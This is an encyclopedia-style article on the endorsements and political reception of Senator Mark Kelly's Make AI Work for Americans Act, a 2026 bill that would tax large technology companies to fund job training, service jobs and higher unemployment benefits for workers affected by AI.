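# Endorsements and political reception of Senator Mark Kelly's Make AI Work for Americans Act

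## What the bill would do and how it came about

The Make AI Work for Americans Act is a bill in the United States Senate that would tax large technology companies and spend the money on workers whose jobs artificial intelligence changes or eliminates. Mark Kelly, a Democratic senator from Arizona, introduced it on September 24, 2026. Its three new taxes would finance a federal trust fund, the AI Horizon Fund, which would pay for job training, paid service jobs, help for small businesses and higher unemployment benefits.

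Kelly introduced the bill alone, and no other senator had formally signed on as a cosponsor when the congressional newspaper Roll Call covered it the next day in *Tech taxes would drive Kelly's labor-focused 'AI Horizon Fund'* (2026). Its public endorsements come from people and organizations outside Congress, including union leaders, former federal officials and Arizona mayors. Much of the published comment on Kelly's ideas is about his earlier policy plan or AI taxes in general. The bill differs from that plan in several respects, so reactions to the plan don't necessarily apply to the bill.

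### From the roadmap to the bill

The earlier plan is AI for America, a policy roadmap that Kelly released on September 17, 2025. His press release, *Kelly Releases AI for America* (2025), opened with two forecasts for 2030: 12 million job transitions in the United States, and data centers that could consume up to 12 percent of the country's electricity. The first number counts moves between jobs as demand for labor grows in some fields and shrinks in others, not people out of work.

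In *AI for America*, Senator Mark Kelly complained that few of the many AI policy plans already published explained who would pay. He proposed a fund, financed by leading AI companies, to prepare workers for an economy that uses AI, with union apprenticeships as a favored model. The fund would also invest in energy and water systems so that the cost of supplying data centers would not be added to household utility bills. Kelly wanted the fund's spending to be mandatory, which in federal budgeting means that it continues without a new decision by Congress each year. He also wanted a governing structure that would shield the fund from short-term political and business pressure.

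Kelly deliberately left open how the roadmap would be paid for. He listed some possible charges: on large-scale use of public resources such as power, water and land; on profits from advertising tools that run on AI; and on windfall revenue from AI. He called the list "a starting point for conversation". He also suggested that money from outdated federal programs could supply part of the initial investment.

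For months the fund remained a suggestion. Bloomberg Tax's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* reported that nobody had yet introduced AI tax legislation in Congress, and compared Kelly's idea with one from the candidate Tom Steyer, who wanted to charge a fraction of a cent for large-scale corporate use of AI. That changed in June 2026, when Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont introduced a bill to give the government a stake in AI companies. Roll Call counts Kelly's bill as the second major one aimed at sharing the wealth of AI firms.

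Two of the three taxes in Kelly's bill resemble revenue ideas in the 2025 roadmap. The idea of drawing on advertising profits became a tax on advertising revenue, and the idea of drawing on windfalls became a tax on excess profits. The third tax, on AI use itself, was not in the roadmap. None of the three corresponds to the roadmap's charge for using power, water and land.

### Kelly's argument for it

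Kelly announced the bill in a Senate floor speech on September 22, 2026, two days before he introduced it. He started with the space shuttle, which he used to fly. He described shuttle flight as continuous danger, in which the crew has to read the data, ignore the noise and respond when an alarm sounds, according to long extracts in *In a Senate Floor Speech, Arizona Senator Mark Kelly* (2026), a post on the liberal political site Blog for Arizona.

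Kelly said that Washington was ignoring Americans' fears about AI and that "nobody is steering the ship." He said President Donald Trump had dismissed those fears as a "hoax" and a "sick conspiracy" and saw no need for new guardrails. He said House Speaker Mike Johnson considered Congress unqualified to write such guardrails and wanted to hold a summit at some later date, after a seven-week recess.

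Much of the urgency in Kelly's speech came from warnings within the industry that AI could cause catastrophic damage, including one that it "will kill us all by the end of the decade". The bill's provisions, as Roll Call describes them, all concern revenue, jobs and benefits, and do not address that danger. The 2025 roadmap did have a chapter on public trust in AI, and Roll Call notes that Kelly's wider plan raised questions about safety for commercial users and in the military.

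Kelly justified the taxes by arguing that AI companies are growing rich from a technology that learned from humanity's accumulated research, knowledge and work. He said the bill would make them "give some of that wealth back to us", which he did not think they would do voluntarily. O'Sullivan (2026), in *Mark Kelly announces plan for AI regulation*, a report for the Phoenix radio station KTAR, also quotes him on Arizonans who wake up wondering whether their jobs will be automated that day and whether their children will have careers. National polling supports a milder version of this concern. In an August 2026 Gallup survey cited by Roll Call, 27 percent of respondents worried that technology could soon make their job obsolete, with younger workers more likely to worry.

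Kelly's tone toward the companies had hardened over the year. In the roadmap he had invited them to be "good partners" and appealed to their own interests by arguing that an industry that strained the workforce and the power grid would lose public support and run short of skilled people. In the speech he talked about "holding the tech industries accountable". In both he insisted that the United States must keep its lead in AI, and he told the Senate that the country could protect workers without giving up innovation. He closed with the appeal "No one else is coming to the rescue", as quoted by O'Sullivan.

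### The three taxes

The digital advertising tax would apply to large companies' revenue from online advertising, so a company could owe the tax even in a year when its advertising business lost money.

The **excess profits tax** would apply to AI companies' profits above a level that the bill defines. For example, if a company's level were $1 billion (a hypothetical figure) and it made $1.4 billion in profit, it would owe the tax on $400 million. It would owe none if it made $900 million or lost money.

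The **AI usage tax** would be based on the amount of data that an AI system processes or generates. Andrew Leahey (2026), a tax commentator who finds some of the bill's choices odd, reports that it puts a price on "computational processing", measured in units of 10 kilobytes of binary data. Ten kilobytes holds roughly 10,000 characters of plain English text, or about 1,700 words. A short written answer from a chatbot would be a small fraction of a unit, while a one-megabyte image would be about 100 units. Rival bills would instead impose a token tax, which is a tax on the small units of text or other data (tokens) that an AI model processes.

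Roll Call describes the bill's targets as "the largest technology companies" but gives no tax rates or size thresholds. News coverage usually calls them Big Tech, a term O'Sullivan illustrates with examples such as Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta. That list explains the term and doesn't establish which companies the bill would tax. The taxes would also affect these companies differently. The first tax would most affect a company that earns most of its money from advertising, while a company that sells access to AI models and carries no advertising would owe nothing under that tax but could still owe a good deal under the usage tax.

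The early coverage includes no revenue figure for the taxes. Roll Call asked Kelly's office how much they might raise in a year and had received no reply when it published its story.

### The fund and its council

Revenue from all three taxes would go into the AI Horizon Fund, a federal trust fund. Such a fund is a Treasury account that receives money from designated sources and can be used only for purposes set in law. Kelly's announcement, *Kelly Introduces Bill to Make Sure Big Tech Pays Fair Share* (2026), broadly describes those purposes as supporting workers, jobseekers and communities while the economy changes.

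The new taxes on technology companies would take time to bring in money, so the bill would start the fund with a $30 billion appropriation, which the fund would repay to the Treasury over time. The tax receipts would then have to pay for current programs as well as the repayment, and if they fell below expectations, one or the other would suffer. Roll Call notes that the plan depends on technology companies continuing to earn high profits, including from advertising.

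A council of AI experts would oversee the fund, with members from labor, higher education and workforce development. This follows the roadmap, in which Kelly wanted educators, workers, unions, experts and industry to guide the spending. Organized labor has taken particular notice of the council because it would give unions some say over the spending as well as a share of the training programs.

Accounts differ on whether the fund would still pay for infrastructure. O'Sullivan writes that companies' contributions would go toward worker training and growing power and water needs, which was the plan in 2025. Roll Call, which quotes from the bill text, attributes the energy proposals to Kelly's broader plan and lists only worker and business programs under the bill. Kelly's summary in his floor speech mentioned training, service jobs and support for people who lose their work, but not power or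 water. Roll Call's version is probably right, although the text it quotes includes "community benefits" among the fund's aims, which could cover infrastructure.

### What the money would pay for

The fund would pay to train workers for new jobs and for changes in their current jobs. Some of the detail comes from supporters, whose statements Kelly's office published as Senator Mark Kelly's *Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026). Karla Schumann of Teamsters Local 104, a union branch, writes that the fund would support apprenticeships. Michael Crow, the president of Arizona State University, mentions AI literacy, college-level education and the needs of mid-career workers.

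The roadmap explains Senator Mark Kelly's ideas more fully, though its proposals are not necessarily in the bill. In it he called for unions, employers and colleges to design courses together for particular industries, and for credentials that workers could earn in Arizona and have recognized by an employer in Georgia. He wanted the training to cover more than AI jobs, and his examples included building energy infrastructure for data centers and a 10-day program at the Maricopa community colleges that prepares people for work in semiconductor manufacturing.

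The bill would create a grant program for what it calls "paid service-to-career pathways". According to Roll Call, these would lead into work that relies on human judgment, trust, physical presence, communication and relationships. Elder care and classroom support seem to fit that description, and the aim is apparently to steer people toward jobs that software is less likely to take over. Gene Sperling, who directed the National Economic Council under Presidents Clinton and Obama, calls the program a major expansion of national service in his endorsement. He expects it to help people starting their careers, who could gain experience and managerial skills in a service job if AI had closed off the entry-level job they would otherwise have taken. The civil rights leader Al Sharpton says in another endorsement released by Senator Mark Kelly's office that the paid work would carry a credential.

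**Entrepreneurs and small businesses.** The bill would also support entrepreneurship and small-business programs, the part with the least public detail. The idea traces back to the roadmap, where Kelly listed starting a business, alongside retraining, as one of the paths a displaced worker might choose.

The bill's most concrete provision is an unemployment benefit of at least 75 percent of a worker's former pay for 26 weeks. Someone who had earned $1,000 a week would receive at least $750 a week, or $19,500 over the full 26 weeks.

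The size of this improvement depends on where the worker lives. Blake (2026) explains in *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*, an article about a separate Senate proposal, that states largely run unemployment insurance and that the amount and duration vary. Blake gives the current standard as up to 26 weeks. For many workers, then, Kelly's bill would increase the weekly payment more than the number of weeks. In a hypothetical state that pays at most $400 a week, the same worker would collect up to $10,400 over 26 weeks under existing rules, and $9,100 more under the bill.

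A percentage floor like this gives higher earners larger payments unless a cap limits them. Without a cap, a worker who had earned $3,000 a week would be entitled to $2,250 a week. Roll Call's account mentions no cap and no change to eligibility rules.

The benefit could also use up money quickly. If the fund paid the whole $19,500 for each worker and spent nothing on its other programs, the initial $30 billion would cover about 1.5 million people for 26 weeks. If states kept paying their existing benefits and the fund supplied only the difference, $9,100 per worker in the hypothetical state, it would cover about 3.3 million.

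The bill's effect also depends on which unemployed workers would qualify for higher benefits. In his roadmap, Senator Mark Kelly placed more generous unemployment insurance within an "AI economic adjustment program", and he criticized earlier federal aid for workers who lost jobs to foreign trade as underfunded and too slow for a changing labor market. A program only for people displaced by AI would have to establish that AI caused each layoff, which is hard when an employer cuts staff for several reasons at once. Roll Call describes the bill's increase without any such condition, and Sharpton speaks of a stronger safety net for people who lose work "through no fault of their own", which is close to the ordinary test for unemployment insurance. On that reading, a worker whose factory closed for reasons unrelated to AI would also receive the higher benefit.

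## Gina Raimondo and other former officials and executives who back the bill

Gina Raimondo, Commerce Secretary under President Joe Biden, endorsed the bill on the day Kelly introduced it. She now runs RAISE US, a nonprofit that helps states and employers prepare workers for an economy that uses AI. Its funders include technology companies of the kind the bill would tax. In her statement, Raimondo praises Kelly and his legislation but doesn't mention the taxes. Some other endorsers with careers in government or technology cite the money the bill would raise from the industry as a reason for their support.

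### Raimondo and RAISE US

Raimondo, a Democrat, was governor of Rhode Island from 2015 to 2021, and Northeastern Global News credits her with making community college free for the state's residents. As Commerce Secretary she oversaw the CHIPS Act, which subsidizes U.S. semiconductor factories. Environmental permitting stalled the first proposals, and she recalls hearing that breaking ground would take seven years. She worked with senators from both parties to classify chip production as a national security matter, which let the projects bypass the permits, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Former Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Says Federal Government Unlikely To Respond Effectively* (2026), a report on a talk she gave in November.

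The chip program also shaped her ideas about training. In a *New York Times* essay from March 2026, which the Indian newspaper DT Next reprinted in edited form, she wrote that the new plants couldn't find enough people skilled in tool maintenance and electrical engineering. Companies reported the shortage to states and colleges, including the Maricopa community colleges in Arizona, which built accelerated certificate courses. Kelly used a program at the same colleges as an example in his roadmap.

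Raimondo and Eric Holcomb, a Republican former governor of Indiana, launched RAISE US on June 25, 2026. It began with more than $500 million and a target of $1 billion in multi-year commitments. Allen (2026) reported in *RAISE US, new group to help steer AI-era workforce, wins new corporate funding* that commitments had passed $735 million by late October, with new money from Apple, AT&T, the Bezos family, Google and Walmart. Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and the OpenAI Foundation had backed the group from the start. It doesn't disclose individual donations, so outsiders can't tell how much of its budget comes from technology companies.

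The Decoder, a technology news site, questioned the group's independence because these companies stand to gain the most from widespread use of AI. RAISE US has a partial safeguard in its Policy Lab, which designs and tests policy ideas and takes no corporate contributions, according to the Rockefeller Foundation's *Gina Raimondo and Eric Holcomb Launch RAISE US* (2026). Corporate money can still pay for the rest of the group's work. The group's advisers come from well beyond the technology industry and include Liz Shuler, president of the AFL-CIO union federation, and Paul Ryan, a former Republican Speaker of the House. The corporate funding is a reason not to read Raimondo's general praise of Kelly's bill as support for taxing the donors, though it doesn't show that they shaped what she said.

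RAISE US works mainly through governors, because states control most workforce programs and can change their own business taxes. Its first partners are Arkansas, Connecticut, Maryland and Utah. It wants more apprenticeships and short courses tied to vacancies, and public training money that depends on whether people get jobs, not on how many enroll. It also wants states to give employers a financial reason to retrain workers before laying them off.

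Two of its ideas concern income. Wage insurance pays part of the difference when a displaced worker takes a lower-paying job. If someone who earned $1,000 a week could find only a job paying $800, the insurance would cover part of the $200 difference. Short-time compensation pays partial unemployment benefits to workers whose employer cuts everyone's hours instead of laying some of them off.

Raimondo also wants to change unemployment insurance. In a June interview, Masters of Scale's *A bipartisan fight for workers in the age of AI* (2026), she complained that it replaces very little income for people who earned more than about $80,000, and that it cuts off anyone who starts a business or goes back to school. Kelly's minimum benefit of 75 percent of former pay would address her first complaint, as long as benefits weren't capped at a low amount. Roll Call's account of the bill includes nothing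 that would address the second.

The two programs overlap a good deal. In Maryland, RAISE US is helping to expand a state service year into health care and education, and it plans an accelerator for displaced workers who want to start businesses, according to the Maryland Governor's Office. Kelly's bill would pay for service jobs and entrepreneurship programs nationally. The initial $30 billion for his fund is about 40 times what RAISE US had raised by October. Someone who wants these ideas tried on a large scale has a reason to welcome the bill, whatever they think of its taxes.

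### What Raimondo's endorsement covers

Raimondo's three-sentence statement appears in Senator Mark Kelly's *Leaders and Stakeholders Support for the Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026). She says that legislators in Washington and the states must start acting now to help Americans through the transition to an AI economy. She writes, "We can't leave workers behind — as we have in the past", and says that winning the global competition in AI depends on this. She also applauds Kelly "for his leadership on this issue in Congress and for his legislation", but doesn't mention the fund, the unemployment benefit or any other provision.

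Her reference to the past is partly personal. Her father lost his job of about 30 years at age 56, when the Bulova watch factory in Providence closed in the 1980s and production moved abroad. In a PBS NewsHour interview in June, Raimondo said her father understood the economic case for the change but thought he "deserved a bridge to another chapter of work". She attributes much of the country's present political division to its failure to plan for the loss of manufacturing.

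Raimondo's argument about global competition is based on political consent. She expects that very high unemployment would cause unrest and then regulation severe enough to stop AI in the United States, leaving China ahead. On this view, spending on workers also protects the industry. Kelly made a similar appeal to the companies in the 2025 roadmap. Business leaders may find this argument easier to accept than the claim that they owe the public a share of their wealth.

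In an interview with Masters of Scale, Raimondo said that private and philanthropic money should pay for the first experiments with such programs, because governors and state legislatures won't risk public funds on something untried. When her interviewer suggested that the government would have to pay once the ideas had been shown to work, she replied, "That's our theory of the case." She was endorsing public spending, but her answer didn't specify which taxes would raise the money.

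Raimondo has been careful on taxes. When Chalfant (2026) asked her in June about proposals for the government to take stakes in AI companies, for *Raimondo launches AI project with backing of tech giants*, she said that RAISE US was "not planning to wade into the national tax debate" at that point. Speaking for herself and not for the group, she also said that government ownership made her "queasy". Kelly's bill doesn't involve government ownership, so this objection doesn't apply to it.

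The tax changes that Raimondo has favored work differently from Kelly's. In her March essay, she suggested that states try taxes that reward companies for keeping workers and penalize them for layoffs. Boak (2026), in *One of the Democratic Party's brightest stars is co-founding a group*, reported that RAISE US was exploring changes to corporate taxes to keep people employed. If an insurance company replaced 500 clerks with AI software, Raimondo's kind of tax would charge the insurer for the layoffs. Kelly's usage tax would depend on the data the software processed, and the amount would be the same if the insurer had kept the clerks. Raimondo has also said that responsibility for workers belongs to all companies, "not just tech companies", which fits awkwardly with taxes aimed at one industry. She may well support Kelly's taxes, but her public statements don't establish that she does.

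She also told Boak in June that she had little hope of bold federal action in the next few years. On November 18, eight weeks after endorsing the bill, she told the Harvard audience that she had "almost no confidence" that the federal government would act before a massive crisis. She plans to have tested state programs ready for Congress to copy when that crisis comes. Holcomb favors state action even more strongly. The National Governors Association quotes him as saying that the best workforce ideas "almost never originate in Washington".

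Kelly's bill is in some tension with that plan because it would start national programs before RAISE US knows which of its pilots work. Raimondo could reasonably answer that Congress moves slowly enough for the results to arrive in time.

Raimondo comes from the business-friendly side of the Democratic Party, so her endorsement makes it harder to dismiss Kelly's bill as the work of people who dislike AI. Axios' *Raimondo charts moderate AI lane, leaves door open to 2028 run* (2026) placed her on that side of the party in April, citing her opposition to universal basic income (regular cash payments to everyone) and to European-style regulation.

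### Four other former officials

Gene Sperling, the former director of the National Economic Council, addresses the taxes most directly. He calls the revenue proposals "admirably detailed" and says that those who profit when AI displaces workers should help pay for those workers' next careers. He also connects the bill's parts, arguing that unemployment benefits must be large enough to support a family while a worker prepares for a new job, starts a business or moves into national service. Workers who have to take the first available job to pay the rent would get little use from a training place.

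Sperling's defense of the taxes relies on a link between profit and job losses that the taxes don't measure. A company could owe the digital advertising tax without having put anyone out of work. His argument is still serious if the aim is to charge the industry as a whole, because nobody could trace each lost job to a particular AI product.

Bharat Ramamurti, a former deputy director of the same council, says people want Congress to act quickly so that AI benefits workers, "not just wealthy investors and executives". He credits the bill with "many good ideas" for steering the adoption of AI in a direction that favors workers, but doesn't specify which ideas he means. This goal is broader than helping people after a layoff, since it concerns what employers use AI for. The provisions reported so far do little to steer adoption, apart from training workers whose current jobs are changing.

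Erika McEntarfer is a former commissioner of the Bureau of Labor Statistics, which produces the official employment figures. She refers cautiously to AI's "potential disruption" and welcomes policies that would help both people starting out and those displaced in mid-career. She doesn't claim that AI has already caused large job losses, and her support doesn't depend on that claim. In June even Raimondo said that there was no crisis yet and that companies were still hiring. Holcomb, at the November event, warned against taking a low unemployment rate as proof that AI was doing no harm. He's right that a national average can hide harm in particular occupations, but it isn't evidence of that harm.

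Mieke Eoyang, a former deputy assistant secretary of defense for cyber policy, mentions rising costs as well as job displacement, and wants the benefits of AI to reach more than a few people. She praises Kelly for paying attention to what "real Americans" worry about. She doesn't discuss any provision and, despite her background, doesn't mention security.

### Two former technology executives

Jon Shirley, a former president, chief operating officer and director of Microsoft, says the companies bringing in AI "should pay to fix the societal harms it will cause". This resembles the usual argument for making a factory pay to clean up its pollution, which is that a company that profits from a product should also bear the costs the product imposes on others. Shirley calls the bill "the right way to start" and adds that success will take effort from private companies and government.

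Jason Goldman worked at Google and Twitter before becoming the first White House chief digital officer, under President Barack Obama. He says that in his years building internet platforms, "I watched policy arrive years after the consequences did." He likes that the bill would strengthen protections before the disruption and that the industry would pay, so that workers don't bear the cost alone.

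Goldman described that experience more fully at the September 2025 Arizona event for Kelly's roadmap, covered in ASU News' *Sen. Kelly, ASU President Crow discuss AI industry workforce training* (2025). He said that people in Silicon Valley sincerely believe at the start of a boom that their technology will improve the world, and that this "fever" leads them to treat any harm as a bug to fix later. His point is useful because it explains why even well-meaning executives, not just greedy or dishonest ones, would leave the problem too late.

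Neither man represents a current AI company. Shirley's endorsement is his own, and Microsoft's funding of RAISE US is not a position on the taxes Kelly proposes.

### Would early support work?

These endorsers mostly share the belief that the government should build support for workers before large job losses arrive. The argument is strong because colleges need time to design courses and hire teachers, and states need time to change their benefit systems, while an employer can announce a thousand layoffs in a day. Money spent on training and benefits will still do some good if the losses turn out to be small, but large losses may do damage that lasts for decades if nothing is ready. The economist David Autor, who advises RAISE US, made this point at its launch about the "China shock", the loss of American manufacturing jobs to Chinese imports. He said that telling people to find another job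 was no policy at all, and that the country is still suffering the consequences.

In *Mark Kelly's government-heavy approach to AI*, a commentary on Kelly's 2025 roadmap, Robb says federal worker training has a "lousy track record". Kelly wrote in the roadmap that the programs had too little money. Robb thinks the deeper problem is that the government can't predict which jobs private employers will need to fill. Raimondo concedes in her essay that many workforce reforms have disappointed, and she proposes having employers identify the skills they need and paying schools for results.

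The closest precedent is Trade Adjustment Assistance, the federal program for workers who lost jobs to foreign competition, which combined training with longer unemployment benefits. Peter Schochet and colleagues (2012), in *Estimated Impacts for Participants in the Trade Adjustment Assistance Program*, compared participants with similar workers who had claimed ordinary unemployment benefits and followed both groups for four years. Participants did worse at first, when many were in training. By the fourth year they were working about as many weeks as the comparison group but still earning less. The comparison may understate the program's benefits, since a worker whose whole industry has moved abroad can have worse prospects than someone with the same age, education and past pay who lost a job for another reason.

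Benjamin Hyman (2018) avoided that problem in *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* Government investigators decided whether trade had caused a layoff, and some approved more cases than others. Cases were assigned to investigators almost at random, so Hyman could compare workers who differed mainly in which investigator they got. Using records on about 300,000 workers, he estimated that approval raised a worker's total earnings over ten years by about $50,000. The yearly gain shrank over the decade and had disappeared by the end.

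Hyman's method is the more convincing of the two, and his result counts against the view that federal retraining can't work. The fading gains are a concern for Kelly's bill, though. If new skills lost their value within ten years in the era of trade shocks, AI could make new skills obsolete sooner, and workers might need to retrain more than once. Both studies covered help that came after a layoff, so neither measures how much more a worker would gain from a system built in advance.

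Economists and commentators who want to prepare early also disagree about which programs to create. The economist Ioana Marinescu, in an interview with the newsletter empiricrafting, proposes "AI Adjustment Insurance" modeled on the trade program, with extended benefits, retraining and wage insurance. The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* argues that Congress should strengthen general unemployment insurance and avoid special programs, because nobody knows which workers AI will hit. A subsidy for radiologists, for example, would have been wasted if radiologists kept their jobs.

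That objection has little force against Kelly's unemployment benefit, which appears to cover workers whatever the cause of their layoff. It is a stronger objection to the training and service grants, because someone has to choose the occupations. Robb sees a drawback to the benefit too, since higher payments can slow the return to work, as he says happened in parts of Western Europe. But he accepts that a larger safety net could be appropriate if AI destroys jobs much faster than it creates them.

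### Supporters of the 2025 roadmap

A year earlier, Kelly's roadmap had attracted nearly two dozen public supporters, including Shirley, Arizona State University president Michael Crow and Julie Su, a former acting labor secretary under Biden, according to the Washington Examiner's *U.S. Sen. Mark Kelly presents 'AI for America' roadmap*. The roadmap was less definite than the bill because Kelly had so far asked only for "contributions from leading AI companies".

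Shirley and Ramamurti have commented on both the roadmap and the bill. Shirley said in 2025 that companies and the market couldn't solve these problems alone, and he included data centers' electricity demands among them. In his statement on the bill, he concentrates on workers and is firmer about who should pay. Ramamurti found "some great ideas" in the roadmap, according to *In the News*, Senator Mark Kelly's collection of reactions. His praise for the bill is similarly general.

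Su's reasoning shows why support for the roadmap doesn't automatically carry over to the bill. She said Kelly's 2025 proposals would make those who profit from AI responsible for sharing the gains with workers, an argument that would apply equally well to the bill. At the Arizona event she compared AI with the assembly line, which she said benefited working people because they had a say in the change and won protections such as the minimum wage and the 40-hour week. But ASU News also quotes her asking, about data centers, why private companies should upend public goods without doing more to meet their own needs. The bill wouldn't charge data centers for their use of power, water or land.

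Others welcomed the roadmap without committing to a tax. Obama wrote that "we need more ideas like the ones" Kelly outlined. The MIT economist Daron Acemoglu called the report "a good starting point" and emphasized the companies' responsibility for energy and infrastructure as well as skills. Third Way, a center-left think tank, was glad to see Kelly "thinking seriously" about jobs and energy and wanted more Democrats to do the same. It also wanted to "support innovators", and its post did not mention making AI companies pay.

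## Unions, civil rights leaders and Arizona officials who back the bill

Labor unions have a more direct stake in Kelly's bill than the former officials and executives do. Union members could lose work to AI, union training programs could receive grants from the AI Horizon Fund, and people from organized labor would sit on the council that oversees the money. Two national union presidents and the leaders of two Arizona union locals endorsed the bill on the day he introduced it. So did Al Sharpton, the attorney general of Arizona, the mayors of the state's two largest cities, a tribal governor and the president of Arizona State University. Kelly's office published their statements that day in its list of supporters.

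### What the unions like about it

Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers, is the union leader who most clearly supports the taxes. She says the bill "ensures that a Big Tech tax contributes directly to the workers and communities" going through the change. She also likes that it would bring "labor and workers to the table" and help people at every stage of their careers. She argues more broadly for regulation, saying that unbridled markets aren't enough. She calls innovation and safety "two sides of the same coin," though what she wants on safety goes beyond what the bill is known to contain.

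In July 2025, Weingarten's union set up the National Academy for AI Instruction, which trains teachers to use AI, with $23 million from Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. If courses for working teachers qualified for grants, the academy would be an obvious applicant. The same companies help fund Raimondo's nonprofit. Raimondo avoided the subject of taxes in her endorsement but Weingarten addressed it, which is some evidence that taking the industry's money doesn't determine what an endorser says about taxing it.

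Sean O'Brien, general president of the Teamsters, commends Kelly for a bill that "focuses on the dignity of work" and supports workers "as their job evolves". He wants working people to have a part in "responsible implementation" of AI, but he doesn't mention who would pay. O'Brien has courted Republicans more than most union leaders have and spoke at the party's 2024 convention. His support may therefore matter to senators who would ignore Weingarten, though it gives them little reason to accept the taxes.

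The bill would do less to address the Teamsters' best-known worry about automation. The union has campaigned in several states for laws that require a trained human in heavy self-driving trucks. Kelly's bill, as Roll Call describes it, would still let a freight company replace a driver with software, and the driver would get a higher unemployment benefit and perhaps a place in a training program. That help is worth having, but it would compensate drivers for losing their jobs, which the state campaigns aim to prevent.

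Jim McLaughlin leads Local 99 of the United Food and Commercial Workers, which represents grocery workers in Arizona. He says the bill "holds big tech companies accountable" for AI's effects on workers and communities, and that people "deserve a voice in what comes next". But supermarkets usually make the decisions that matter most to his members. If a grocery chain used AI to run its stores with fewer staff, the bill's taxes would fall on large technology companies, and the chain would be affected only if its suppliers raised their prices.

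Karla Schumann of Teamsters Local 104 speaks most openly about what unions could gain. She praises the fund's support for apprenticeships, which combine paid on-the-job training with classes, and predicts that under the bill "unions will continue to thrive for generations to come." In many trades, a union and a group of employers run the apprenticeship program together and pay for it with contributions negotiated in their contract. A federal grant would cover some of that cost and let the program take more people, many of whom would become union members.

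This interest doesn't make her argument wrong. Robb's objection about predicting employers' needs mostly doesn't apply to joint apprenticeships, because an employer who takes on an apprentice already has a use for the skill. But these programs can grow only as fast as employers create openings, so they may shrink during the kind of mass layoffs the bill is supposed to prepare for.

### Council seats and decisions at work

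Weingarten, O'Brien and Tucson's mayor, Regina Romero, all speak of workers "at the table". The fund's council is the provision that best fits the phrase. Its labor members could, for example, press the fund to support two-year apprenticeships over short online courses, or to offer training places in towns that have just lost a large employer.

A place on the council wouldn't give workers a say in how their own employer uses AI. A warehouse could still introduce pace-setting software without consulting anyone unless a union contract or another law prevented it, and only about one American worker in ten belongs to a union. O'Brien's phrase "responsible implementation" suggests that he wants influence over such decisions, but the reported provisions don't require employers to consult or bargain with their staff.

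The council could also create a conflict of interest, because unions and universities would have representatives on it and could apply for the money it oversees. That is hard to avoid when the people who know most about training also provide it. Federal law already bars members of local workforce boards from voting on services they would provide, and Congress could apply a similar rule to Kelly's council.

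### The AFL-CIO's principles

The AFL-CIO, the country's largest federation of unions, has focused more on the workplace. It set out principles for AI in an October 2025 report, according to FedScoop, a government technology news site. Kelly and Brian Fitzpatrick, a Republican representative from Pennsylvania, later wrote to President Trump and other officials urging them to adopt the principles. They sent the letter before Kelly introduced his bill, and it doesn't show that Fitzpatrick supports the bill or its taxes.

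Kelly and Fitzpatrick asked that employers tell workers how they use AI, what data they collect and how they reach decisions, and that human judgment "remain central" at work. They also asked that workers have what the Gila Herald's *Bipartisan lawmakers urge the Trump Administration to adopt AFL-CIO’s worker-centered AI principles* calls "meaningful recourse" when an automated system affects their assignments, evaluations or employment. They wanted the administration to include unions, frontline workers and workforce experts when it makes AI policy.

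If a hospital used AI to schedule its nurses and rate their performance, the principles would let a nurse know that software had rated her and what information it used, leave the final decision to a person, and allow her to challenge it. Kelly's bill would raise her unemployment benefit if the hospital laid her off, and she might train for another job. She would be better off with both, because the principles would help her while she was employed and might save her job, while the bill would help her mostly after she had lost it.

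New taxes and a trust fund need an act of Congress, but the administration could largely put the principles into federal policy, guidance and procurement without one, as Kelly and Fitzpatrick wanted. For instance, an agency buying AI software for its own staff could refuse any product that didn't let employees appeal its decisions.

Labor's wider program includes both money and bargaining power. *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI* argues that workers need "countervailing power as employers deploy AI". It is the second brief in a series that the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank close to the unions, produced with the AFL-CIO Tech Institute and two other groups. The first brief covered strengthening unemployment insurance. Kelly's bill would do much to improve unemployment insurance, but its known provisions would not make bargaining easier.

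It's unclear whether the AFL-CIO has endorsed the bill. Its president, Liz Shuler, commended Kelly and Fitzpatrick for their letter in Senator Mark Kelly's *Kelly, Fitzpatrick Lead Bipartisan Letter Backing AFL-CIO AI Principles to Protect Workers*, and said the federation looked forward to working with members of both parties who put "working families over tech billionaires". The federation isn't among the first 17 supporters on Kelly's list for the bill, but the list is longer than that. Targeted News Service carried a September 28 release from Kelly under a headline about support rolling in "from Labor, Workforce Leaders".

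Weingarten's and McLaughlin's unions belong to the AFL-CIO but take their own positions, so their endorsements don't establish whether the federation backs the bill. The Teamsters left the federation in 2005. McLaughlin was also president of the Arizona AFL-CIO when he backed Kelly's 2025 roadmap, according to the Washington Examiner, but he signed his statement on the bill only as president of Local 99.

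### Al Sharpton and the National Action Network

The National Action Network, a civil rights organization that Sharpton founded and leads as president, sent Kelly a letter supporting the bill. In his published statement, Sharpton says the bill rests on the idea that companies profiting from AI have "an obligation to the workers that technology displaces". He then praises the job training, the paid work and the stronger safety net.

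He doesn't mention race in the statement, and the reported provisions would apply to workers of every background. They could still matter a good deal to the people his organization represents. The unemployment rate for Black Americans has long been well above that of white Americans, often about double, so a higher unemployment benefit for everyone would disproportionately help Black workers. The effect would be weaker if many of them didn't qualify. States generally require a minimum record of recent earnings, which can exclude people in low-paid or irregular jobs.

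Sharpton's organization could also benefit from the spending. Eleven days before Kelly introduced the bill, Sharpton (2026) presented the organization's new AI literacy program in *If AI Is the New Language of Power*, an opinion article for the Washington Informer. The program aims to help marginalized communities gain "economic agency", and it would be a plausible candidate for training grants if community groups could apply. The article also suggests that Sharpton's interest in AI training came before the bill.

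The Washington Examiner named Claudia Ruiz of UnidosUS, a Latino civil rights group, among those who endorsed Kelly's earlier plan, the 2025 roadmap.

### Arizona's officials

Kate Gallego, the mayor of Phoenix, and Regina Romero both link their support to money from the AI industry. Gallego appreciates Kelly's commitment to ensuring that "some of the profits from artificial intelligence" go to workers. That wording fits the excess profits tax better than the tax on AI usage, which a company could owe in a year without profits. Romero says more bluntly that workers deserve skills, support and the chance of a stable future "paid for by the AI corporations."

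Both cities could gain if the fund sent its grants through local agencies. Phoenix's workforce board directs federal job training money within the city, and Pima County does the same for Tucson. In August 2025, Romero and the city council unanimously rejected Project Blue, a proposed data center complex, after Tucson residents protested about the water and electricity it would use. Kelly's roadmap, released the next month, suggested a charge for such use that might have benefited Tucson, but he left it out of the bill.

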